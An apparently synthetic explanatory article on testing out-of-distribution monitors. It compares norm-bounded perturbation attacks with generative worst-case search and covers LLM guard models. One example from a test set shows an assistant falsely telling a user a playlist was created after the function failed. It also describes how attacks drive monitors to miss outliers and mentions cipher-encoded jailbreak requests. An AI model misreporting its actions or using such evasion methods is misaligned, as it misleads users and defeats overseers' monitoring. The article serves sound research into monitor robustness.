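# Testing out-of-distribution monitors for language models: generative worst-case search compared with norm-bounded perturbations

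## What an out-of-distribution monitor does and how its robustness is tested

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is a program that checks each input to a machine learning system and flags those that look too different from the reference data, which are the data the system was developed on. Inputs that belong with the reference data are called inliers, and the rest are outliers. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that receives a photograph of a cat. Without a monitor, the classifier will label the cat as some traffic sign. The classifier's own confidence is a poor warning, because a network can be confident about meaningless inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*,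 fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, the network assigned its answers an average probability of 91%.

Developers of language models have the same problem with conversations. In one test conversation, a user asks an assistant to create a playlist called "Gym Beats" with three songs. The assistant calls the playlist function, the function returns an error, and the assistant congratulates the user on the new playlist. The example comes from the MOOD benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). Feng, Srivastava and colleagues built the benchmark to study failures that developers did not foresee. They trained a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe, and deliberately left this kind of deception out of its training data. The guard model flagged 0.6% of the 1,458 conversations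 in this test set.

### Familiar and safe are different things

Feng and colleagues distinguish a guard model, which judges whether an input is safe, from an OOD monitor, which judges whether it resembles data seen before. A guard model should flag a harmful request of a well-known kind, but an OOD monitor need not, because the request is familiar. For the opposite case, they machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, while the guard model combined with an OOD score (the Mahalanobis distance, explained below) flagged 98.4%. The combination therefore did very badly as a safety filter, since the conversations were harmless, but it worked as intended as a detector of unfamiliar text.

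Inputs can be unlike the reference data in two ways. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, separate semantic shift, where inputs of a new kind appear, from covariate shift, where the kind stays the same but the appearance changes. If the reference data are traffic signs, a cat is a semantic shift and a traffic sign in fog is a covariate shift. Most research on OOD detection focuses on semantic shifts, but a score may respond to either. The combined monitor flagged the Swahili conversations even though their meaning was unchanged and only their surface form differed.

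Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use familiarity to judge safety. They fit their monitor only to safe text and treat any large deviation as a possible threat. They argue that an attacker has to depart from the regularities of normal language to exploit a model, so a good description of normal use makes a catalogue of attacks unnecessary. The approach is attractive because nobody can list future attacks, but it suits strange-looking prompts better than the playlist conversation, where nearly every word is ordinary. When Feng and colleagues added two OOD scores to their guard model, it flagged 0.7% of such conversations, up from 0.6%. An OOD monitor responds only to the kinds of unfamiliarity that its score measures, so it may miss failures that are "out of distribution" in the sense that no developer foresaw them.

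### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Mathematically, a monitor is a function f that takes an input x and returns a number f(x), its score, which is larger the less x resembles the reference data. The monitor flags x when f(x) exceeds a threshold t. Builders have to choose t, and they usually do it by deciding how many false alarms they can live with. The false positive rate, α, is the share of acceptable inliers that the monitor flags. Feng and colleagues pick t so that

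P( f(x) > t ) = α, for x drawn from safe inliers,

and set α at 1%. Their test set of safe inliers holds 2,160 conversations, so about 22 of them land above the threshold.

Recall is the share of inputs that should be flagged that the monitor does flag. For an OOD monitor these inputs are outliers, and for a guard model they are unsafe conversations. The 0.6% for the playlist deception is a guard model's recall. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also causes more false alarms. Averaged over seven kinds of unforeseen failure, the guard model's recall was 33.7% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%.

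To compare monitors without choosing a threshold t, researchers mostly use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as t varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that this area equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier. If three outliers score 2, 5 and 9, and three inliers score 1, 3 and 4, the outlier scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

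However, the AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one group is far more common than the other, which is the normal situation in deployment. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are outliers. A monitor with 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate catches 95 outliers but also flags about 10,000 inliers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The AUROC would be the same if half the inputs were outliers. It also includes performance at thresholds no operator would use, such as one that flags most inliers.

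Papers can also use similar names for different error rates. Ganguly and colleagues (2026) report a "false positive rate at 95%", the share of safe prompts that a monitor flags once its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) has a measure with nearly the same name but counts inliers as the positives, so a false positive is an outlier that the monitor misses. Comparing the 2017 figures with the 2026 ones therefore means comparing misses with false alarms.

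### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

Two scores recur in work on text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability p to each token given those before it. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, a few very odd ones hardly change it in a long text. If 98 tokens have probability one half and two have probability one in a thousand, the perplexity is about 2.3. Feng and colleagues found this dilution in practice. Perplexity helped against extreme flattery, where many tokens are unusual, but not against deception about function calls, where few are.

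Perplexity can also be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC news articles, gave it articles from other sources, and used the perplexity of its summaries as an OOD score. The score reached an AUROC of 0.909 on informal stories from Reddit, but only 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which is worse than guessing. The model's summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was to write "All images are copyrighted" in place of a summary, and a model can assign high probability to a stock phrase, which gives it low perplexity.

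The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, works on a model's internal representation of an input. The network turns the input into a vector v, called an embedding. The builders compute the mean μ of the reference embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. The squared distance is

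D² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ).

Ren and colleagues use D² itself as the score. Taking the square root changes the units but not the order in which inputs rank.

A two-dimensional example shows what the matrix does. Suppose the reference data are centred at (0,0) and vary independently along the two axes, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. The points (3,0) and (0,3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the centre. For (3,0), D² is 3²/1² = 9, so D is 3. For (0,3), D² is 3²/3² = 1, so D is 1. D is larger for (3,0) because a step of three units is more unusual in the direction where the data vary less.

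The threshold determines whether the monitor flags either point. If the reference data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a threshold distance of 2.45 gives a 5% false positive rate, and the monitor flags (3,0) and accepts (0,3). For a 1% rate, the threshold rises to 3.03, and the monitor accepts both points.

The rescaling matters a lot in real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and got an AUROC of 0.733 with plain distance from the centre and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance. In Ren and colleagues' summarisation experiments, a Mahalanobis score on the embeddings of the summaries beat perplexity on all five outlier sets. The method was used on images before it was applied to text. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures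 the distance to the centre of the nearest class at each layer of a classifier.

### Two ways to look for a miss

All the figures so far come from fixed collections of outliers. They don't show whether a monitor that flags one outlier would also flag a slightly or thoroughly different version of it. A robustness test searches for the worst case, which is the version with the lowest score. If that score falls below the threshold, the monitor has missed an outlier. Two families of tests do this, and both can be written as minimising the same function f over different sets of inputs.

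The norm-bounded test begins with a known outlier, x_out, and searches its immediate neighbourhood:

minimise f(x) over all x with ‖x − x_out‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, often the largest change to any single number in the input, and ε is a small constant. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used such perturbations against image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, changing each colour value by at most 0.5 or 2 on a scale of 255. Karunanayake and colleagues define a monitor as robust if its verdict is right for every change within the bound, which also rules out false alarms on slightly altered inliers.

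This test fixes the starting outlier and limits the size of the change. Because the change is tiny, a picture of a cat still shows the same cat, and nobody has to check the label again. Within that limit, the search can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image separately, which can create patterns that no camera would produce.

Generative worst-case search replaces the neighbourhood with a generator g, a program that turns a code z (a short list of numbers) into a complete input:

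minimise f(g(z)) over all codes z.

The variation model is the set of all inputs that the generator g can produce. Yoon and colleagues call their version of this search Evaluation-via-Generation. The generator, and so the general kind of outlier, stays fixed while the search varies the codes. These might control the angle and colouring of one picture or the whole content of a new one. Two inputs from neighbouring codes may differ in every pixel. The search cannot find misses outside the variation model, however many there are.

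The two tests can give different results for the two-dimensional monitor. With the threshold still at 3.03, the monitor flags the known outlier (4,0), whose distance is 4. A norm-bounded test that may shift each coordinate by up to 0.5 finds its lowest score, 3.5, at (3.5,0). The monitor flags that point too, so it passes. In the generative test, suppose the code z is an angle and the generator produces the circle of radius 4 around the centre, which runs through the same outlier. The lowest scores are at the top and bottom of the circle. At (0,4) the distance is 4/3, or about 1.33, which is far below the threshold, so the monitor fails.

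The point (0,4) is a miss only if it really is an outlier, and it is so near the centre of the reference data that it might be an ordinary inlier the generator produced by mistake. Yoon and colleagues say that a careful choice of generator can ensure that every output is an outlier. The whole result depends on that choice, whereas a norm-bounded test stays close to an input that somebody has already labelled.

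Both tests report a worst case, not how often the monitor fails. A monitor that fails on one code in a billion can have the same minimum score as one that fails on every second code. A search that finds no miss also doesn't show that none exists, unless it comes with a proof, because it may have settled in a local minimum when there is a lower score elsewhere.

### What "realistic" can mean

Yoon and colleagues object that the perturbations in norm-bounded tests are "unlikely to occur naturally" and offer generated outliers as a more realistic alternative. "Realistic" could mean that the inputs might occur in ordinary traffic, that an adversary would plausibly send them, or that the test result predicts how the monitor will do on later, real shifts. A test can be realistic in one of these senses and not the others, so the evidence has to be judged against each.

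The most literal standard for test inputs is ordinary traffic, and the surest way to meet it is to use real traffic. OpenAI does this to test models before release by taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Even this sample leaves out business customers, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that hand-written, synthetic or adversarial prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. A worst-case search also selects for low scores and ignores how often an input would occur, so it may generate a natural-looking image of a cat that no user will ever upload.

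An adversary's inputs need not look natural. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, grade attackers by how much freedom they have. The most constrained attacker may change a given input only in ways that no human could detect. Others may make visible changes that preserve the content, send any input that looks genuine to a person, send any input that carries a required payload, or send any input at all. As an example of visible changes, they describe someone who illegally streams a boxing match past an automated copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. These changes need not be invisible, because viewers who want to see the fight will tolerate them.

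Norm-bounded tests fit the most constrained attacker. Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on defences against such perturbations has mostly studied games unconnected to any specific security concern. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls norm-bounded perturbation "a toy game" that is valuable for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but is not a model of real security. Generative search better fits an attacker who must send something that looks genuine, but many attackers of language models do not have to. The jailbreak examples of Feng and colleagues include requests in a simple letter cipher, which look nothing like everyday writing and which a generator of fluent prose would be unlikely to produce. Both tests also assume that the tester can read f(x) as often as necessary, while an outsider may see only whether a request went through and may have few attempts.

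A test that fails both of those standards could still be useful if monitors that do well on it also do well later. The evidence from image classifiers is mostly discouraging. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. Because more accurate models tend to do better everywhere, they measured robustness by how much better a model did on shifted images than its accuracy on standard images would predict. Robustness to artificial changes, including norm-bounded perturbations, often carried over little or not at all to new, unmodified photographs. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports more mixed results. Robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur very well, but other common artificial corruptions show no such correlation.

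OpenAI can directly check how well its replay method predicts a language model's behaviour, because it can repeat its measurements after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for GPT-5.4 on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. These forecasts are of how often the model misbehaves, and do not measure how often a monitor would notice. An equivalent check for a monitor would compare its results on a robustness test with its recall on the unfamiliar inputs that arrive after release.

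## Experiments with small perturbations of images

Norm-bounded tests of OOD monitors came from research on image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can change a classifier's answer. Researchers usually look for such changes with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues applied to classifiers in 2017. The search starts at a random point close to the original image and computes a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the classifier's error. It moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any value that has left the permitted radius, and repeats. To test a monitor, researchers follow the gradient of the monitor's score instead. PGD is the most common attack in the work that Karunanayake and colleagues surveyed.

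Several groups turned the method on monitors in 2019. Part of the appeal was that the tools already existed.

### Failures at a very small radius

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, pointed out that perturbations can make a monitor accept outliers or reject inliers. A car's monitor might accept an altered picture of a mailbox, which the classifier then labels a stop sign, or reject an altered stop sign, so that the car fails to stop. They therefore perturbed outliers to make them score as familiar and inliers to make them score as strange. The perturbation radius was 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the search took ten steps.

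One of the main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, as inliers and six other collections as outliers. The best existing monitor combined outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images, with ODIN, a rescaled version of the classifier's confidence. At a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, this monitor missed 4.17% of outliers without the attack and 99.02% with it. Its AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.343, so a perturbed outlier usually scored as more familiar than a perturbed inlier. With German traffic signs as the inliers, the same monitor missed only 14.14% of perturbed outliers, but a Mahalanobis monitor went from missing 1.31% of outliers without the attack to missing all of them with it.

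Large networks can also be vulnerable to small perturbations. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested how well a large vision transformer, pre-trained on a huge image collection, could tell CIFAR-100 images (the inliers) from CIFAR-10 images (the outliers). These are "near" outliers because both collections consist of small photographs of everyday things. With a Mahalanobis score, the transformer reached an AUROC of 0.980, compared with about 0.96 for people. Perturbing 128 of the outliers by up to 1/255, while leaving the inliers unchanged, reduced the AUROC to 0.413.

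Two remedies helped. The first is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background term:

relative D² = D² to the nearest class − D² to the reference data as a whole.

An image that is unusual in a way unrelated to the classes gets a large value for both terms, and the subtraction cancels much of it. With this score, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.718. The second remedy is to average the scores of several networks. In a separate run with the relative distance, two networks ended at AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.685 individually and 0.786 when their scores were averaged.

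The Mahalanobis monitor was no more robust to attack on far outliers than on near ones. Photographs of house numbers look very different from CIFAR-100 images, and the monitor separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. The attack reduced this to 0.345, lower than for the near outliers. Fort calls this weak evidence because it rests on one pair of datasets, but it suggests that a monitor's success on easy outliers does not predict its robustness.

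One of these experiments varied how many values the search could change. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the software first enlarges each 32-by-32 photograph. In the main experiment, the search could alter all 442,368 colour values of the enlarged image. When Fort let it alter only the 3,072 values of the original photograph, with the same monitor and radius, the AUROC fell to 0.931, compared with 0.413 in the main experiment. The relative distance also lost its advantage, with an AUROC of 0.901. A radius of 1/255 is therefore a poor measure of a test's difficulty unless the tester also reports how many values the search could change.

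### Training monitors on perturbed images

The standard defence is to train on the attack's own output. In 2019 Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf introduced ACET, which searches around each training outlier for the nearby image that makes the classifier most confident, and then trains the classifier to be less confident about that image. ALOE, the defence that Chen and colleagues proposed, perturbs the training inliers as well. It chooses the network's weights to minimise

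(average over inliers of max L_in(x + δ)) + λ × (average over outliers of max L_out(x + δ)),

where each maximum runs over all changes δ within the radius. L_in is large when the classifier gets an inlier's class wrong, L_out is large when it is confident about an outlier, and λ sets the balance. ATOM, from 2021, adds a separate class for outliers. It selects training outliers close to the boundary with the inliers, because most randomly chosen ones are too easy to improve the monitor, and perturbs half of them.

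On the original test, ALOE combined with ODIN raised the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.343 to 0.927 without reducing performance on unperturbed images. But the miss rate was still 41.59% on CIFAR-10 and 88.50% on CIFAR-100.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that such defences had passed easy tests. They saw no reason to stop at a radius of 1/255, since images perturbed by up to 8/255 look the same to people. They retrained the defences for the larger radius and attacked the monitor's score directly, perturbing both inliers and outliers. With the classifier's plain confidence as its score, ALOE had kept an AUROC of 0.913 in its developers' test, but it scored 0.287 in this one. The two tests used different outliers, so the radius may not explain the whole gap, but no other earlier defence scored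 above 0.415 against the same attack. ATOM's developers had prepared it only for perturbed outliers. It scored 0.447 when the attack perturbed only outliers and 0.067 when it perturbed inliers as well.

Their own monitor, ATD, did much better. It uses features from a classifier that already resists perturbation, and a small generator produces features for made-up outliers. A second network learns to separate inliers from real and made-up outliers while an attack perturbs the real images. ATD's AUROC was 0.943 on unperturbed images and 0.693 when a 100-step attack perturbed both inliers and outliers. Most of this robustness came from the features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used an ordinary classifier's features instead, the AUROC under attack was 0.029. Even 0.693 is too low to rely on, because the perturbed inlier still gets a higher outlier score than the perturbed outlier in about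 three pairs out of ten.

### Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the monitor

Some defences, such as OSAD, had looked robust because their developers tested them only with perturbations meant to fool the classifier, not the monitor. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that kind of attack on OSAD with CIFAR-10 inliers, and its monitor kept an AUROC of 0.813. The AUROC fell to 0.544 when they aimed the perturbations at the monitor.

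*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 post-hoc monitors, which work on a finished classifier without retraining it. It perturbed inliers using four attacks on the classifier and measured how well each monitor separated them from unperturbed inliers. Most did badly. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes and a perturbation radius of 4/255, the plain confidence score had an AUROC of 0.041 against PGD, probably because PGD makes the classifier very confident in a wrong class and this monitor treats confidence as a sign of familiarity. The two monitors based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.9995 and 0.952 against the same attack, but the first scored only 0.529 against a simpler one-step attack. None of these figures is a worst case for the monitors, because none of the attacks was designed to fool them. A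 Mahalanobis score did badly in Fort's experiments, where the attack targeted the score itself.

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag an inlier that someone has perturbed to fool the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues treat accepting such an image as a failure, while Chen and colleagues treat it as correct, because a slightly altered image of a dog still shows a dog and is therefore still an inlier. In Chen and colleagues' check on CIFAR-10, no monitor flagged more than 13% of such images. Their view fits the definition of an OOD monitor better, but an operator who wants a warning whenever the classifier may be wrong needs a different kind of detector, or a second one.

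### Proofs by interval bounds

A search can only report the worst input it found, but certification calculates a limit that no input within the radius can exceed. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) did this for OOD monitors using interval bound propagation.

A network unit with weights (2, −1) and input (0.5, 0.2) outputs 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. If each input number can change by up to 0.01, the output is highest when the first number rises and the second falls, which gives 2 × 0.51 − 0.19 = 0.83. It is lowest in the opposite case, 2 × 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.77. Every input within this radius, tested or not, therefore gives an output between 0.77 and 0.83. Repeating the calculation for each unit gives a set of intervals, which become the inputs to the next layer. Continuing through the last layer gives an upper limit on the classifier's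 confidence.

The limit is safe but often too loose. Suppose a second unit has the same weights as the first, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval calculation treats the two outputs as if they could vary independently, so it gives a range of −0.06 to 0.06. These errors grow from layer to layer, so for an ordinary network the final limit is usually too loose to be useful.

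Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the network so that the provable limit on its confidence is small around outliers. They call the resulting monitor GOOD. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, they proved that no change of up to 0.01 per colour value would raise the classifier's confidence in any class to 22.7%. A completely uncertain classifier would assign 10% to each of the ten classes.

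They also computed the AUROC in two ways. The adversarial AUROC uses the worst images that a search found, and the guaranteed AUROC uses the proven limits, so the true worst case lies between the two. The table gives both for CIFAR-10 inliers and CIFAR-100 outliers, with only the outliers perturbed, at a radius of 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

| Training method | AUROC, unperturbed | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
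|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD, limits applied to 80% of training outliers | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, limits applied to all training outliers | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Both versions of GOOD are provably more robust than outlier exposure, because their guaranteed figures are higher than the 0.110 to which a search has already reduced outlier exposure. GOOD cannot be ranked against ACET in this way, because ACET's true worst case lies somewhere between 0 and 0.745. ACET may well be better, but nobody can prove it. GOOD's guarantees are weak in absolute terms, since 0.423 is worse than guessing and 0.542 is barely better.

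In the last row, the training is too strict. The training outliers came from a large web collection that includes pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, so forcing low confidence on all of them also lowers confidence on inliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore prefer the 80% version. The method works very well when inliers and outliers are easier to separate. With house numbers as the inliers and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.973 at a radius of 0.03.

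*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) introduced a successor, ProoD, which combines a normal classifier with a certified network that separates inliers from outliers. ProoD keeps almost all of the normal accuracy and detection performance. However, Azizmalayeri and colleagues judged in 2022 that certified monitors could not yet compete with adversarially trained ones at a perturbation radius as large as 8/255.

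### Results from 2024 to 2026

Newer methods have improved on particular baselines without solving the problem. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) uses the theory of stable physical systems to train the network so that a disturbed embedding tends to return to a fixed point. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) adjusts existing scores, without changing the training, by favoring inputs whose scores are stable. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of the plain confidence score from 0.038 to 0.527, a large gain that still leaves it close to guessing. A version built on a different score reached 0.571 and 0.585 against two variants of the attack. ATD's 0.693 from 2022 is higher, but ATD needs special training and the experiments differ too much to rank the methods.

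The strength of the search affects the result even at a fixed radius. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) covers a closely related task, spotting defects from a handful of normal examples. Its strongest attack accounts for every component of the defence, including the random ones. On most measures, this attack lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 more than a standard 20-step PGD attack with the same radius of 8/255. A robust AUROC measured with a standard attack may therefore be too high by about that much.

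A weak search can make a monitor look much more robust than it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that a network's output may be constant around an outlier, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. They used 500 steps and five restarts, and also tried perturbations computed on other models, but warned that some of their adversarial figures might still be too high.

Certification avoids this problem but can produce many false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) covers a related task, detecting images perturbed to fool a classifier. In a CIFAR-10 experiment at a radius of 2/255, its detector flagged every perturbed image and 90.5% of the clean ones. At 1.5/255, it flagged 99.5% of the perturbed images and 80% of the clean ones. The detector raises far fewer false alarms when the radius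 limits the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one value.

### What a norm-bounded test can establish

The monitors in these experiments mostly did badly, but the test has several advantages. It defines the permitted inputs exactly, so it is clear whether a given image counts. Another group can repeat it given just the radius, the resolution, and the number of steps and restarts. Azizmalayeri and colleagues could overturn earlier claims largely because those claims were precise enough to retest. As long as the radius is small, a perturbed outlier is still an outlier. For some monitors, the test can also produce a proof that covers every input within the radius, which no search through examples can do.

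A failure reveals a defect in the monitor even if nobody would ever send the perturbed image. If a change of 1/255 turns a confident "outlier" into a confident "inlier", the score must depend heavily on something other than what the picture shows.

Because the test searches for the worst case, it does not measure how often the defect will matter. If each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph moves up or down by 1/255, there are 2^3072 possible patterns, and the search selects one. An attacker without the monitor's gradients may do much less damage. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed one-step perturbations on other monitors and tried them on ATD, its AUROC never fell below 0.865, compared with 0.693 for the direct attack.

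Passing the test is also weak evidence about inputs beyond the radius. Even a radius of 8/255 is only about 3% of the range of a colour value. Shifting a photograph of a white cat against a dark wall one pixel to the left changes some values along the cat's outline by most of the full range. The shifted picture looks the same to a viewer but lies far outside the radius, so a norm-bounded test around the original photograph never includes it.

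## Experiments that search a generative model for the worst case

A generator of cat pictures can produce the shifted cat and cats in other poses and colours. But nobody has labelled the new pictures, so the tester needs another way to check what they show.

### A search for images that fool a classifier

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, developed an early search of this kind and aimed it at image classifiers, not monitors. They began by training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator took a label as well as a code, so it could draw a handwritten 7 on request. The search looked for a code that was supposed to give a 7 but whose image the classifier read as another digit. It minimised

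L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. L₀ is small when the target classifier gives the wrong answer. L₁ penalises codes far from a random starting point, because without it the search might return the same image every time. L₂ is small when a separate classifier, trained alongside the generator, still recognises the intended digit. This term discourages a cheap solution in which the search turns the 7 into a genuine 1 and the target classifier is right to call it a 1.

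L₂ is only a stand-in for human judgement, so Song and colleagues also showed each image to five crowd workers and took the majority vote. Workers could answer that an image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. An image counted as a success only if the majority chose the intended label. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority vote matched the correct label 99.6% of the time.

One of the targets was a certified digit classifier. Its developers had proved that no perturbation of up to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, could fool it on more than 5.8% of images. The search produced 10,000 images that it misclassified, and the workers confirmed 88.8% of them as the intended digit. The proof still holds because it did not cover newly generated images. The 88.8% measures how often the generator produced the intended digit, not the classifier's error rate, since all 10,000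 images fooled the classifier. For the digit 1, the figure was only 57.3%.

Adversarial training protected against the search no better than certification did. The best published perturbation attack on one adversarially trained digit classifier succeeded on 10.4% of images. The search again found images that fooled this classifier, and the workers confirmed 85.2% of them. The two percentages measure different things, but they leave little doubt that the classifier's robustness within the radius did not extend to the generator's images.

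A perturbation attack can reach a similar success rate if the radius is large enough, but the images then look altered. When Song and colleagues paired these images with real ones, people picked out the altered image 92.9% of the time for one classifier and 87.6% for another. Generated images looked more natural, but people still picked them out 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

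### How Evaluation-via-Generation searches for a miss

Yoon and colleagues applied this kind of search to OOD monitors. They chose generators whose outputs should be outliers whatever the code, rather than having people check each image. Their inliers were the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Their outliers were house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which are still outliers when tilted or recoloured, and celebrity faces from CelebA.

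They built three variation models for each outlier collection:

- The affine model has five settings. It rotates a real outlier by up to 45 degrees, moves it up to 10 pixels in each direction, rescales it by a factor of 0.9 to 1.5 and slants it by up to 30 degrees.
- The colour model has four settings, for the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of a real outlier.
- The GAN model is a StyleGAN2 generator trained on the outlier collection. It turns a code of 64 numbers, a point on the surface of a sphere, into a new house number or face.

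In all three cases the monitor's score can have many local minima, and a method that only moves downhill may stop in a shallow one. Yoon and colleagues therefore turned the minimisation into a sampling problem. They defined a probability density over codes z,

p(z) ∝ exp( −f(g(z))/T ),

where f is the monitor's score, g is the generator and T is a constant called the temperature. Codes whose images look familiar to the monitor have a high density. At T = 1, a code that scores 0 has e² ≈ 7.4 times the density of a code that scores 2. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability gathers at the lowest score. So that T would mean the same for every monitor, they rescaled each monitor's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on inliers.

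They drew samples with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. A chain starts at a random code z and proposes a new code z′ by adding random noise. It then either moves to z′ or stays where it is. The noise is symmetric, so a proposal from z to z′ is as likely as one from z′ to z. In the long run, the chain visits codes in proportion to p if the probability a of accepting a proposal satisfies

p(z) × a(z→z′) = p(z′) × a(z′→z)

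for every pair of codes. One solution is to accept every move to a higher density and to accept any other move with probability p(z′)/p(z). Putting in the formula for p gives

a(z→z′) = min{ 1, exp( −[f(g(z′)) − f(g(z))]/T ) }.

The chain therefore always accepts a step that lowers the score, and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which allows it to leave a local minimum. At T = 1, it accepts a step that raises the score by 1 with probability e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and one that raises it by 3 with probability e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

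The paper's appendix gives the rule with the opposite sign and uses E in place of the score without defining E there. If E is the monitor's score, as the main text suggests, the printed rule would steer the chain towards the outliers that the monitor flags most strongly. The rule derived above is the one that fits the stated density, and the low scores in the experiments suggest that the software used it.

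For each monitor and variation model, Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 chains of 2,000 steps and kept the lowest-scoring image from each chain. The search needs the monitor's scores but not its gradients. It also needs a continuous code in which to take small steps, which is harder to arrange for text than for images.

The resulting AUROC is computed from 10,000 inliers and 5,000 images that are each the worst of about 2,000, so it should be far lower than an ordinary AUROC. Suppose one generated outlier in 1,000 scores below the median inlier. The monitor's ordinary AUROC can still be close to 1, but 2,000 independent draws would include at least one such outlier with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.6 after the search may therefore still do well on typical outliers.

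### Results for eleven strong monitors

Yoon and colleagues first tried the search on three monitors known to be weak on blurry and nearly single-coloured images. It found such images, which is some evidence that it works.

They then tested eleven monitors that separate CIFAR-10 from real house numbers with an AUROC above 0.9, though they count ten in the text and list eleven in the table. OE (outlier exposure), CEDA, ACET and GOOD are classifiers trained to give low-confidence predictions on outliers. ATOM and ROWL have extra classes for outliers. CSI and SSD measure distances between features learned without labels, and MD uses the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's features. SNGP is a classifier designed to account for an input's distance from its training data. NAE compresses and rebuilds each image and uses the reconstruction error as its score.

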